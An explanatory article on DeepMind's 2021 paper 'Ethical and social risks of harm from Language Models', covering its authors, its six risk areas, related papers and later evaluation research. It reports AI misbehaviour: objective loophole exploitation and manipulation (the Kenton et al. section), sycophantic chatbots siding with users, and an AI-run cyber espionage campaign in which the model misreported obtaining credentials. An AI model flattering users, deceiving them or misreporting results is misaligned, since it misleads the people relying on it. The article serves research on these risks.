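# The authors of DeepMind's 2021 paper "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models"

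## The December 2021 paper and the people who wrote it

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* is a research paper published on 8 December 2021 by DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It covers language models, which are systems trained to predict text that developers use to build chatbots and assistants. In it, 23 researchers led by Laura Weidinger describe 21 risks of harm in six areas, ranging from discriminatory language to job losses and environmental damage. They call a risk "observed" if it was already well documented in 2021, and "anticipated" if its likelihood still needed study.

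### One of three papers

DeepMind released two other papers on language models the same day. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known model of the time, had 175 billion. Gopher was tested on 152 tasks and outperformed earlier language models on about 81% of those where a comparison was possible. Size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and much less with logic and mathematics.

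The third paper, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), described RETRO, a system that searches a very large database for passages similar to the text so far and uses them to predict what comes next. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters.

DeepMind's official reason for publishing a list of dangers alongside a new model was that developing useful language models requires research into their effects, including the risks. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) gave this reason in *Language modelling at scale*, the announcement on DeepMind's website. They also presented RETRO as a partial response to the risk paper, since a smaller model takes less energy to train and people can compare its output with the passages it drew on. Weidinger and her co-authors also argued that the duty to look for problems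 fell largely on developers. Only a few groups could train such models or even get access to them in raw form, and research was quickly turning into applications, so outsiders had little chance to find the problems first.

Critics were already asking companies to stop building large language models, and Kahn (2021) wrote in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* that DeepMind "tried to inoculate itself" by publishing its ethics team's work alongside Gopher. The dates only partly support this. Work on the risk paper ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, so it wasn't written in a hurry to cover the launch. But DeepMind did choose to release it on launch day, and the two teams overlapped. Of the risk paper's 23 authors, 11 also co-wrote the Gopher paper, whose first author, Jack Rae, commented on drafts of the risk paper. DeepMind told Kahn that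 it had no plans to commercialise Gopher.

### What a language model was in 2021

Gopher did one thing. Software first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model then estimated how probable each possible next token was, given the ones before it. Multiplying those estimates together gives the probability of a whole text:

P(X) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

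Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to real text. DeepMind trained Gopher this way on 300 billion tokens of mostly English web pages, books, news and computer code. To write, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

That procedure doesn't teach a model to answer people. When Rae and colleagues gave Gopher the bare question "What am I thinking?" three times, they got a story about someone awake in bed at 12:37 am, a blog-like note about films to see after the Golden Globes, and a string of further questions. All three could plausibly follow those words on the internet. To get a conversation, the researchers had to insert text before the user's question that described Gopher as a polite conversation partner and began a dialogue for it to continue.

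Prompting worked fairly well, but Gopher still made factual errors. It could discuss cell biology and supply a correct Wikipedia link. It also named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 US Open (it was Emma Raducanu), denied that South America has any French-speaking territory, and answered "No" when asked if it was uncertain about any of this. The team then trained the model further on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, but in 1,400 ratings, people showed no preference for the result over the prompted version.

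Today's assistants start from the same kind of prediction, but their developers also train them on human judgements of good and bad answers and often connect them to search engines and other software. In 2021 these methods were still mostly confined to research. Weidinger and her co-authors note that most chatbots and voice assistants then in use did not run on language models. They were therefore largely forecasting when they wrote about people confiding in a conversational agent.

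### Stochastic Parrots and the dispute at Google

A year before Gopher, the risks of large language models set off a public dispute at Google, DeepMind's sister company. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had forced her out after a conflict over a draft paper. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the draft fell below the company's bar because it ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more energy efficient. He added that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had never offered to resign, VentureBeat reported. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

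On 19 February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. The company told Fortune (2021) that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. A source quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) described an effort to search company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment.

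The disputed paper came out in March 2021 under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits seven people, including Mitchell and three Google-era collaborators missing from the published list.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big is too big for a language model, at a time when the field was competing to build ever larger ones. They cite an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. They point out that the people hit first by climate change rarely benefit from English-language software. They also argue that text scraped from the web overrepresents younger people and richer countries, and that nobody can check the biases of a dataset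 too large to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from Bender and her co-authors' argument that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they usually combine, without any reference to meaning. They argue that people supply the meaning themselves when they read fluent text. The danger is easiest to see in machine translation, where fluency can hide an error. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and her co-authors recommend weighing environmental and financial costs before starting, collecting only as much data as a team can document, and putting more research into approaches other than making models larger.

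The DeepMind authors adopted much of this. In discussing exclusionary language, for example, they borrow the observation that the phrase "women doctors" treats a doctor as a man by default. The two papers differ on how to respond to the risks. Bender and colleagues want researchers to think hard before building a model, since those already committed to a project rarely change course. Weidinger and her co-authors also want training data to be selected carefully, but they hold that every risk on their list can feasibly be mitigated, and that later fixes can be easier than fixes at the source.

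Rae and colleagues lean further in that direction. They argue that retraining a large model is slow and expensive while correcting a finished product is quick, and that what counts as safe depends on the product. A chatbot, for example, should avoid abusive language that a translation program may have to reproduce. They concede that whether this approach works is an empirical question. If the later fixes fail, the mistakes remain until someone trains the next model.

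### An earlier DeepMind paper

DeepMind had also done its own work on the subject. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, March 2021) dealt with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Four of its six authors (Zac Kenton, Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving) later co-wrote the December paper.

Kenton and his co-authors were concerned with mistakes that designers make unintentionally. A designer can choose the wrong training data, reward the wrong thing during training, or fail to specify how the system should behave in situations that training never covered. The system may then produce harmful content, exploit loopholes in its objective, or deceive and manipulate the people it talks to. Safety researchers had mostly worried about machines that act in the physical world, such as cleaning robots. Kenton's group disagreed with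 the view, held by some, that a system limited to words could do little damage.

Kenton and colleagues listed the issues they would not cover: malicious use, users who misunderstand the output, poor performance for speakers of some languages and dialects, undue trust in a system that sounds human, job losses, and benefits that flow mainly to rich countries. The December paper includes all of these in its classification, and they make up much of what it covers. It contains fairly little on misaligned objectives and cites Kenton and colleagues on manipulation, so neither paper alone gives a full account of what DeepMind's researchers thought about these risks in 2021.

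### The 23 authors

Weidinger and Gabriel belonged to DeepMind's AI ethics team. Their co-author Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who was at both DeepMind and the University of Toronto, had written on what it takes to explain an AI system's decisions. Another co-author, Abeba Birhane, who was at both DeepMind and University College Dublin, had criticized how researchers assemble training data. In "Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues quote Birhane as saying it is a fantasy to feed a system everything in the world and expect it to reflect only the beautiful parts.

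Kenton and Irving came from technical safety research. Irving had earlier proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. He is the only person who co-wrote all three papers published on 8 December.

A larger group had spent the year testing Gopher itself. Lisa Anne Hendricks, Maribeth Rauh, Po-Sen Huang and Mia Glaese coordinated the analysis of the model's behaviour. Laura Rimell, Jonathan Uesato and William Isaac worked with Hendricks, Rauh and Huang on what they call distributional bias, which shows up only across many sentences. A model can do harm by repeatedly putting women in the same few jobs, even if each sentence, such as "The woman is a nurse", is harmless on its own. They found no consistent link between a model's size and its gender bias, and changing "was" to "is" in the test sentences could alter the result, which suggests the measurements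 were unreliable. These researchers knew first-hand how little the available tests could establish, and the risk paper's call for better ones seems to reflect that experience.

John Mellor also co-wrote both papers. The others were Borja Balle, Courtney Biles, Sasha Brown, Conor Griffin, Julia Haas, Will Hawkins, Sean Legassick, Tom Stepleton and Myra Cheng, who was also affiliated with the California Institute of Technology.

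That is a wide range of people for a paper on language models, though all of them signed as DeepMind researchers. They acknowledge that the work was a collaboration within their own organisation and ask for more outside perspectives. Outside perspectives matter by their own reasoning, because they argue elsewhere in the paper that the people best placed to recognise a harmful stereotype are often those it targets.

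### Aims, method and limits

The authors wanted to support responsible research on language models, broaden public discussion of the risks, and break those risks into pieces small enough for someone to work on. Because of this last aim, the paper is organised as a catalogue in which most entries set out a problem, examples and complications. The authors warn against treating the entries in isolation, because fixing one can make another worse. Some methods for reducing abusive output, for example, had turned out to bias models against marginalised groups.

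The researchers began by collecting risks that others had raised in academic research, civil society work and the news, and then added their own. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases, a Reuters story about an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and a UNESCO report on submissive female voice assistants. This method is good for covering a wide range of harms but a poor way to find out how likely or serious each one is. The paper grades them only as "observed" or "anticipated".

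The authors consider harm from operating a language model but leave out harm from making one, such as bad working conditions for the annotators who label data. They explain that the energy used in training had received more attention, while the energy used in operation was probably greater. Amazon's cloud division estimated that operating models made up 90% of demand for machine-learning computing, and the chipmaker Nvidia estimated 80–90%. This is a reasonable argument for leaving out the energy used in training, but it doesn't justify leaving out the annotators, whose work is over by the time a model goes into service.

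The paper also excludes systems that combine text with images or robotics, which fits its focus on models that take in and produce text. It leaves out capabilities several years away and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This suits a survey of existing research and reporting, which has little evidence to draw on for systems that don't exist. Even the "anticipated" risks mostly extend something that people had already seen in simpler chatbots or other software. Excluding future capabilities meant that the paper would date quickly if progress was fast.

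The paper's most consequential omission is the benefits of language models. The authors say they see tremendous potential in the technology, but they leave the case for it to separate work and don't weigh the overall benefits against the harms. That is reasonable in a paper that is already long, but it means the DeepMind paper cannot answer the question in the title of Stochastic Parrots, whether a language model can be too big. A laboratory that has already decided to build Gopher can use the paper to learn what to watch for, but not to judge whether Gopher was worth building.

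## The six risk areas and how well they sort harms

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) gave each of their six risk areas a mechanism, their account of how the harm comes about.

| Risk area | Mechanism | Observed risks | Anticipated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust or abusive language in its training data | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
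| Information hazards | The model gives out private or dangerous information that its training data contains or implies | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | The model assigns high probability to false, misleading or poor information | Spreading false information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
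| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper, more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyber attacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | The model engages users in conversation, and they may trust it too much | Stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnic identity | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploiting users' trust |
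| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access to the benefits | More inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

Weidinger and colleagues class 11 risks as observed and 10 as anticipated, with all four malicious uses in the anticipated group. The labels are not fully consistent. One observed risk is that models will lead users to act unethically or illegally, but none of the paper's examples describes anyone doing wrong because of a model. The examples show only that models were bad at moral judgement. GPT-3, for instance, did barely better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of conduct.

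The paper classes disinformation as an anticipated risk, even though a student had already used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. It seems the paper often classes a risk as "observed" when a model has given a bad answer in a test, but classes misuse that way only when someone has done real damage.

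### Where a risk starts and where to fix it

The paper also traces risks to a point of origin, the stage at which a risk arises. This can be the choice of training data, the training process, the amount of computing a model needs, or how people use the model. The origin suggests a remedy. If a chatbot gives out someone's address because it was in the training data, the developer can remove addresses from the data.

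This is only a partial guide, because most risks have several possible remedies and a later one can be easier to carry out. The developer could also train the model with differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one record can affect the result. Weidinger and colleagues warn that both methods may be impractical for text scraped from the web, which leaves product decisions, such as restricting who can use the model and for what. Some remedies lie outside the model. A designer can avoid presenting a voice assistant as a submissive woman, but making a society resistant to false information also requires governments and civil society.

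Sorting harms by point of origin is most useful for telling apart two risks that look identical to the victim. In South Korea, the chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The remedy for this is to keep such data out of training or stop the model from memorising it. But a model can also guess someone's religion or sexual orientation from the way they write, using patterns in other people's writing. Deleting that person's data wouldn't help, so the developer has to prevent the application from making such guesses.

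The definition of an information hazard separates similar harms because it covers only true information. "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" notes that people whom a system misclassifies are equally exposed to discrimination. An employer who wrongly concludes that an applicant is gay can do as much damage as one who guesses correctly, but only the correct guess counts as an information hazard.

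### Why the areas overlap

Questions about suicide are even harder to place. If a user asks for a reliable method and the model answers truthfully, Weidinger and colleagues class the answer as an information hazard. They call it correct but poor because it doesn't recommend a helpline. But much of the danger comes from a person in distress confiding in a chatbot, which would put the case under human-computer interaction. The authors put another case under misinformation, in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves and it answered "I think you should".

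The six areas overlap because they sort harms by different criteria. Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation depend mostly on what the output contains. Malicious use depends on what the user intends, human-computer interaction on how people interact with the model, and automation, access and environmental harms on effects across society. For example, a false news story counts as misinformation if the model produces it by mistake, but as malicious use if someone asked for a false story.

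A fraudster might set up a chatbot to pose as a victim's cousin, invent an emergency and coax out bank details. This is a malicious use that also involves a false story, private information and misplaced trust in a conversation, so it arguably fits four of the six areas.

This overlap makes the classification a poor tool for counting harms. Comparing how much harm two areas cause requires deciding where to put the cases that fit both, and two careful people could decide differently. A team that tests for misinformation and a team that tests chatbots could also each assume that the other is checking medical advice, leaving it untested.

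Sorting the harms by origin would remove some of the double counting, but it would also group stereotypes with leaked bank details, since both come from training data. That grouping wouldn't help a privacy lawyer or a specialist in discrimination. Each of the six areas roughly matches a group of people who already understand the problem. The authors wanted to make the risks easier to work on, so some overlap seems acceptable, and a risk is harder to miss when two groups of specialists are watching it. They called the scheme a starting point, and later versions revised it.

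### Why a larger model can still be wrong

For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues go beyond examples and argue that false statements follow from the way language models learn:

1. Training teaches a model which words are likely to come next.
2. A likely sentence isn't necessarily a true one.
3. Even a model that has learned its task very well will therefore give some false sentences a high probability.
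4. A larger model is better at the same task, so size alone will not fully solve the problem.

They have several reasons for the second step. The web is full of errors, jokes and fiction, and "pigs fly" is a common phrase. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" contain nearly the same words. Some sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true only at certain times. Removing every falsehood from the training data wouldn't be enough. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", which neither sentence supports.

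The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Likelihood is not the same as truth, but the two often go together, and a model can hardly predict chemistry textbooks well without learning a lot of chemistry. The evidence in 2021 was mixed. The authors cite a test on which larger models were worse at telling true claims from false ones, while DeepMind's own results for Gopher showed that size helped with fact-checking. The authors conclude only that scale is insufficient for "fully resolving" the problem, which is consistent with both results.

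Later research supports that conclusion but attributes more of the problem to what happens after the initial training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues agree that some false statements arise from statistical pressure in training, when a model can't distinguish an incorrect statement from a fact. They argue that the problem persists because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p for guessing and zero for saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the expected score for guessing would be p − (1 − p), and guessing would raise the expected score only when p was above one half.

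Kalai and his co-authors therefore want to change how the main existing tests are scored instead of adding new tests for false statements. This may be difficult even where graders allow partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the example of WildBench, which grades answers to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" would probably score lower than a fair answer with small fabrications.

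*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) covers two other explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false statements on all possible inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask. The second is that developers train assistants on human ratings, and people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

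There is also evidence that larger models can estimate reasonably well when they are likely to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This weakens the 2021 argument, because a model that can estimate its own reliability can learn to decline questions it would probably get wrong. In its September 2025 post about the work of Kalai and his colleagues, OpenAI compared two models on a test of short, difficult factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions and got 26% of all the questions wrong. It made about two-thirds fewer errors, although the share of correct answers barely changed (24% for o4-mini and 22% for the newer model).

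Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will come to rely on it. Suppose someone asks each model 1,000 questions. They know the weaker model is wrong half the time, so they act on only 10 of its answers without checking, and 5 of those are wrong. They trust the better model enough to act on all 1,000 of its answers without checking, and 10 of those are wrong.

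So the claim can be true, but only if people's behaviour changes a great deal. The weaker model is wrong 50 times as often, so people would have to act on more than 50 times as many unchecked answers from the better one before it caused more mistakes. They might also trust it with more serious decisions, which would lower that threshold. The 990 correct answers weigh against these mistakes, but the paper leaves out benefits. It also gives no data on how reliance grows with accuracy, so the claim is a reasonable warning about trust but a weak argument against accuracy.

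### What happened to four anticipated risks

**Cyber attacks.** In 2021, code written by language models usually needed a person to correct it. Weidinger and colleagues expected this to change and worried that future tools would produce malicious software. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It describes how a group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

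This is one company's account, but it is enough to move the risk out of the anticipated group. The AI also carried out much of the operation, which goes beyond the help with writing code described in the 2021 entry. False statements were a nuisance for the attackers too, since the model sometimes reported obtaining login details that didn't work.

**Creative work.** The concern in 2021 was that models would produce work similar enough to an artist's to replace it, but different enough to avoid infringing copyright. Some figures are now available for music, although the systems involved generate sound as well as text. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams,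 and Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine listening to these tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

So far this looks more like people trying to cheat the royalty system than listeners abandoning musicians. Deezer's figures may understate the demand, because the company removes AI tracks from its recommendations. It also sells its detection technology, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Listeners may not resist AI music much in future, since 97% of people in a survey Deezer commissioned couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one. Wendel also cites an industry forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028, but most of what Deezer has measured is fraud, which would fall under malicious uses in the 2021 classification.

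**Jobs.** Weidinger and colleagues thought widespread unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. They worried more that new jobs would split into a few well-paid ones and many poorly paid ones, such as checking a model's output. Their unemployment forecast fits the American evidence fairly well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job displacement.

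They did find a gap among young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The 2021 authors had expected trouble for customer service staff, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, lists customer service among the occupations in which employment fell for younger workers but held steady or grew for older ones.

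The study compares young workers in more exposed jobs with young workers in less exposed ones, so a general slump in youth hiring can't by itself explain the gap. But the finding is a correlation, and those jobs may differ in other ways that matter. The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs. The risk is no longer purely a forecast, though its size is still unclear. The 2021 paper didn't predict the division by age.

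**Overreliance on human-like chatbots.** In 2021 the authors expected people to trust chatbots too much because the chatbots seemed human. Some of the best evidence on this risk comes from one of the 23 authors, Myra Cheng, now at Stanford, who has since studied flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

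The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to approve or to disapprove of the participant's behaviour. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right (a 25% difference) and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends (10%). The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

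A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice swayed them just as much. This counts against the 2021 explanation, at least for personal advice. It also suggests that reminding users they are talking to a machine, a remedy the 2021 paper discusses, would do little to reduce the influence of flattery.

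One weakness in the design is that the comparison chatbot wasn't neutral. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people responding to criticism. Cheng's team chose these instructions because users often took neutral replies as approval.

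A later series of studies, with Cheng among the co-authors, did include a neutral chatbot and found smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week experiment, and most discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with the flattering version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. They didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate test with 1,099 participants, one conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

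The harm to an average user is therefore probably modest, but people like the flattery that causes it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. This preference gives developers who train on users' ratings a reason to make chatbots flattering. The 2021 classification has no entry for flattery, and its closest passages are in two separate areas. Chatbots that go along with a user's stereotype come under human-computer interaction, while false answers that strengthen a user's existing opinion come under misinformation.

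## How the six areas became tests and later risk lists

The authors were the first to revise the list. In June 2022 the same 23 people published a shorter version of the paper, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It kept the six areas but renamed the first "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and the last "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms".

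"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" (2022) still gives the total as 21 risks in its abstract, but its headings list only 20. It reduces the 2021 paper's three information hazards to two, leaking sensitive information and inferring it. It also folds unethical advice into the entry on bad medical and legal information, and splits the exploitation of users' trust into two risks, drawing out private information and manipulating people.

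Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, partly because of the student's fake GPT-3 blog post, while unequal access to the benefits moved from observed to anticipated. The authors now called a risk observed if there was evidence of it in language models, so a convincing demonstration seems to have been enough.

They also discuss when a model is "safe enough" to use. They think the answer depends on the application and on who sets the threshold, and that nobody may be able to give the necessary assurance for some very high-stakes uses. Deciding this for a particular model takes more than a list of risks, because someone has to measure how often the model goes wrong and how that affects people.

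### Three layers of testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Six of the paper's 13 authors had worked on the 2021 list. The paper also covers systems that produce images, audio and video. Its authors revised the six areas again, drawing on other researchers' lists as well as their own.

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
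|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity harms |
| Information hazards | Information hazards | Information and safety harms |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms |
| Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious use |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity harms |
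| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |

The fifth area changed most. It still covers overreliance and manipulation, but now also includes deepfakes made without a person's consent and the use of artists' work without permission. In other areas, the later list adds defamation and the exploitation of workers who label data, whom the 2021 paper left out. Surveillance and censorship no longer has its own entry.

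The main proposal is to test for harm in three layers. Capability tests examine the system by itself, including its outputs and training data. Human interaction tests examine effects on the people who use it, and systemic impact tests examine effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

The authors took this approach from safety engineering. In industries that handle hazardous materials, engineers traditionally checked each part of a process for ways it could fail and then added up the results. That method works badly where people and software interact freely, because harm can come from the interaction even if every part works as designed.

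If a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug, researchers running a capability test might ask it several thousand dosage questions in different languages and have doctors mark the answers. The results would show how often the chatbot is wrong in each language, but not whether anyone would take the wrong dose.

To find that out, researchers have to study people using the chatbot, ideally in a clinic or at home. They could record who checks the dose with a pharmacist and whether an on-screen warning makes a difference. They might also need to follow the same people for months, since someone who has had many good answers may stop checking.

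Even a careful experiment can miss a rare harm. Suppose the chatbot gets 1% of doses wrong, and 2% of the people it misinforms take the wrong dose without checking. Then one person in 5,000 takes a wrong dose, so an experiment with 500 people would probably find no cases. If ten million people each asked one question, there would be about 2,000 cases. In a systemic study, researchers would look for these cases in hospital records, and for wider changes such as patients no longer calling their doctors.

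Developers can run the layers at the same time or in any order. Some research on the risks anticipated in 2021 already fits the scheme. Myra Cheng's experiments on flattering chatbots tested human interaction, and the payroll study of young American workers looked for a systemic impact, though it could show only a correlation.

Developers have an incentive to test at the capability layer because those tests are cheaper and faster. A company can run an automated test every day while it trains a model, whereas a six-month study of users may end after the company has replaced the model. Weidinger and her co-authors accept this trade-off and recommend a mixture of methods.

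### How few tests looked beyond the model

The 2023 paper surveys the safety tests its authors and reviewers knew of by 10 October that year. They found 83 tests for representation harms, but 60 of these covered only text, and 17% dealt with stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Many of the tests for discrimination covered only gender or skin colour, leaving out traits such as disability, age, religion and class. Across all areas of harm, 75% of tests targeted text, while four targeted audio and none targeted video.

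In a post about the paper, Google DeepMind (2023) put 85.6% of the tests in the capability layer, 9.1% in human interaction and 5.3% in systemic impact.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) then searched for tests more systematically. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, read the technical documents for leading models, followed citations and invited submissions through a public form. They included tests published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 with reported results from a generative AI system. They collected more than 200 and found the same three gaps: few tests covered anything except text, several known risks had few tests or none, and few tests went beyond the model's output.

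A later summary of this survey says that less than 6% of tests assessed human interaction and less than 10% assessed the wider context. These look like the 2023 percentages with the labels swapped, although the two surveys didn't include exactly the same tests. With either labelling, the 2023 figures show that about one test in seven assessed more than the model itself.

The number of tests is only a rough guide to how well developers can check for a risk, since one good test may be more useful than 20 narrow ones. The authors acknowledge this but argue that having no test at all is a clear sign of a gap. They also excluded methods that nobody had yet tried on generative AI. Psychologists and economists already have methods that could work, so some of the gaps may be easier to fill than they look.

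### Testing in 2025 and 2026

The later summary comes from Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. Its ten authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired in 2021. They argue that companies and governments still rely too much on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) when deciding whether to release or buy an AI system. A benchmark may become useless within months, and a good score doesn't show how the system will perform for a particular group of users.

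They draw three lessons from older industries:

- **Test for what happens in real use, and keep watching after release.** Reports to an American vaccine database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.
- **Keep improving the measurements.** Car safety campaigns at first concentrated on drivers' mistakes. Regulators later turned to the design of the car, and in Europe they eventually included the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.
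- **Pay for institutions that can do the work.** Running HELM, a large set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees for commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

The authors recognise that the comparison with medicines and cars has limits. A drug has a stated purpose, but people can use a chatbot for almost anything, and the same question can produce different answers. The authors therefore want tests for particular uses instead of a single measure of "general intelligence". For example, if developers learn that people often misunderstand code written by an AI system, they can start testing whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs.

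In 2025 the group still found too few studies of people who use AI systems over long periods. The three-week chatbot experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2026 begins to address this gap, though three weeks is short for a habit that may last years. People outside the original group have also used the three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among people who label data for language models, sets out all three.

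### Rules for a chatbot and questions to refuse

DeepMind made early use of the 2021 paper in developing Sparrow, a chatbot that Mia Glaese and other researchers at the lab presented in September 2022. They trained Sparrow to follow 23 rules, which they wrote after consulting experts and studying existing work on language harms, including the paper. For example, Sparrow was not allowed to make threats, offer medical advice or pretend to have a human identity. When people deliberately tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

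Sparrow's designers borrowed concerns from the 2021 paper but did not organise their rules by its six areas. They had to leave out much of the paper because people can't judge harms such as increased unemployment from a conversation, as they can with threats.

Do-Not-Answer, a test set that Yuxia Wang and colleagues released in 2023, follows the classification more closely. It contains 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse. Wang's team kept five of the six areas, with small changes to their names, and divided them into 12 types of harm and 61 specific risks. They dropped the sixth, automation, access and environmental harms, because they were testing for harm in a model's answers. In the terms of the 2023 paper, this is a capability test, so it doesn't measure whether people become dependent on a model.

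### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most detailed reuse of the list comes from a team led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and needed a single scheme for sorting them. They used a method called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. Choose the most suitable scheme that someone has already published.
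2. Sort the collected risks with it.
3. Look for common themes among the risks that don't fit, and change the scheme to make room for them.
4. Repeat until every relevant risk has a place.

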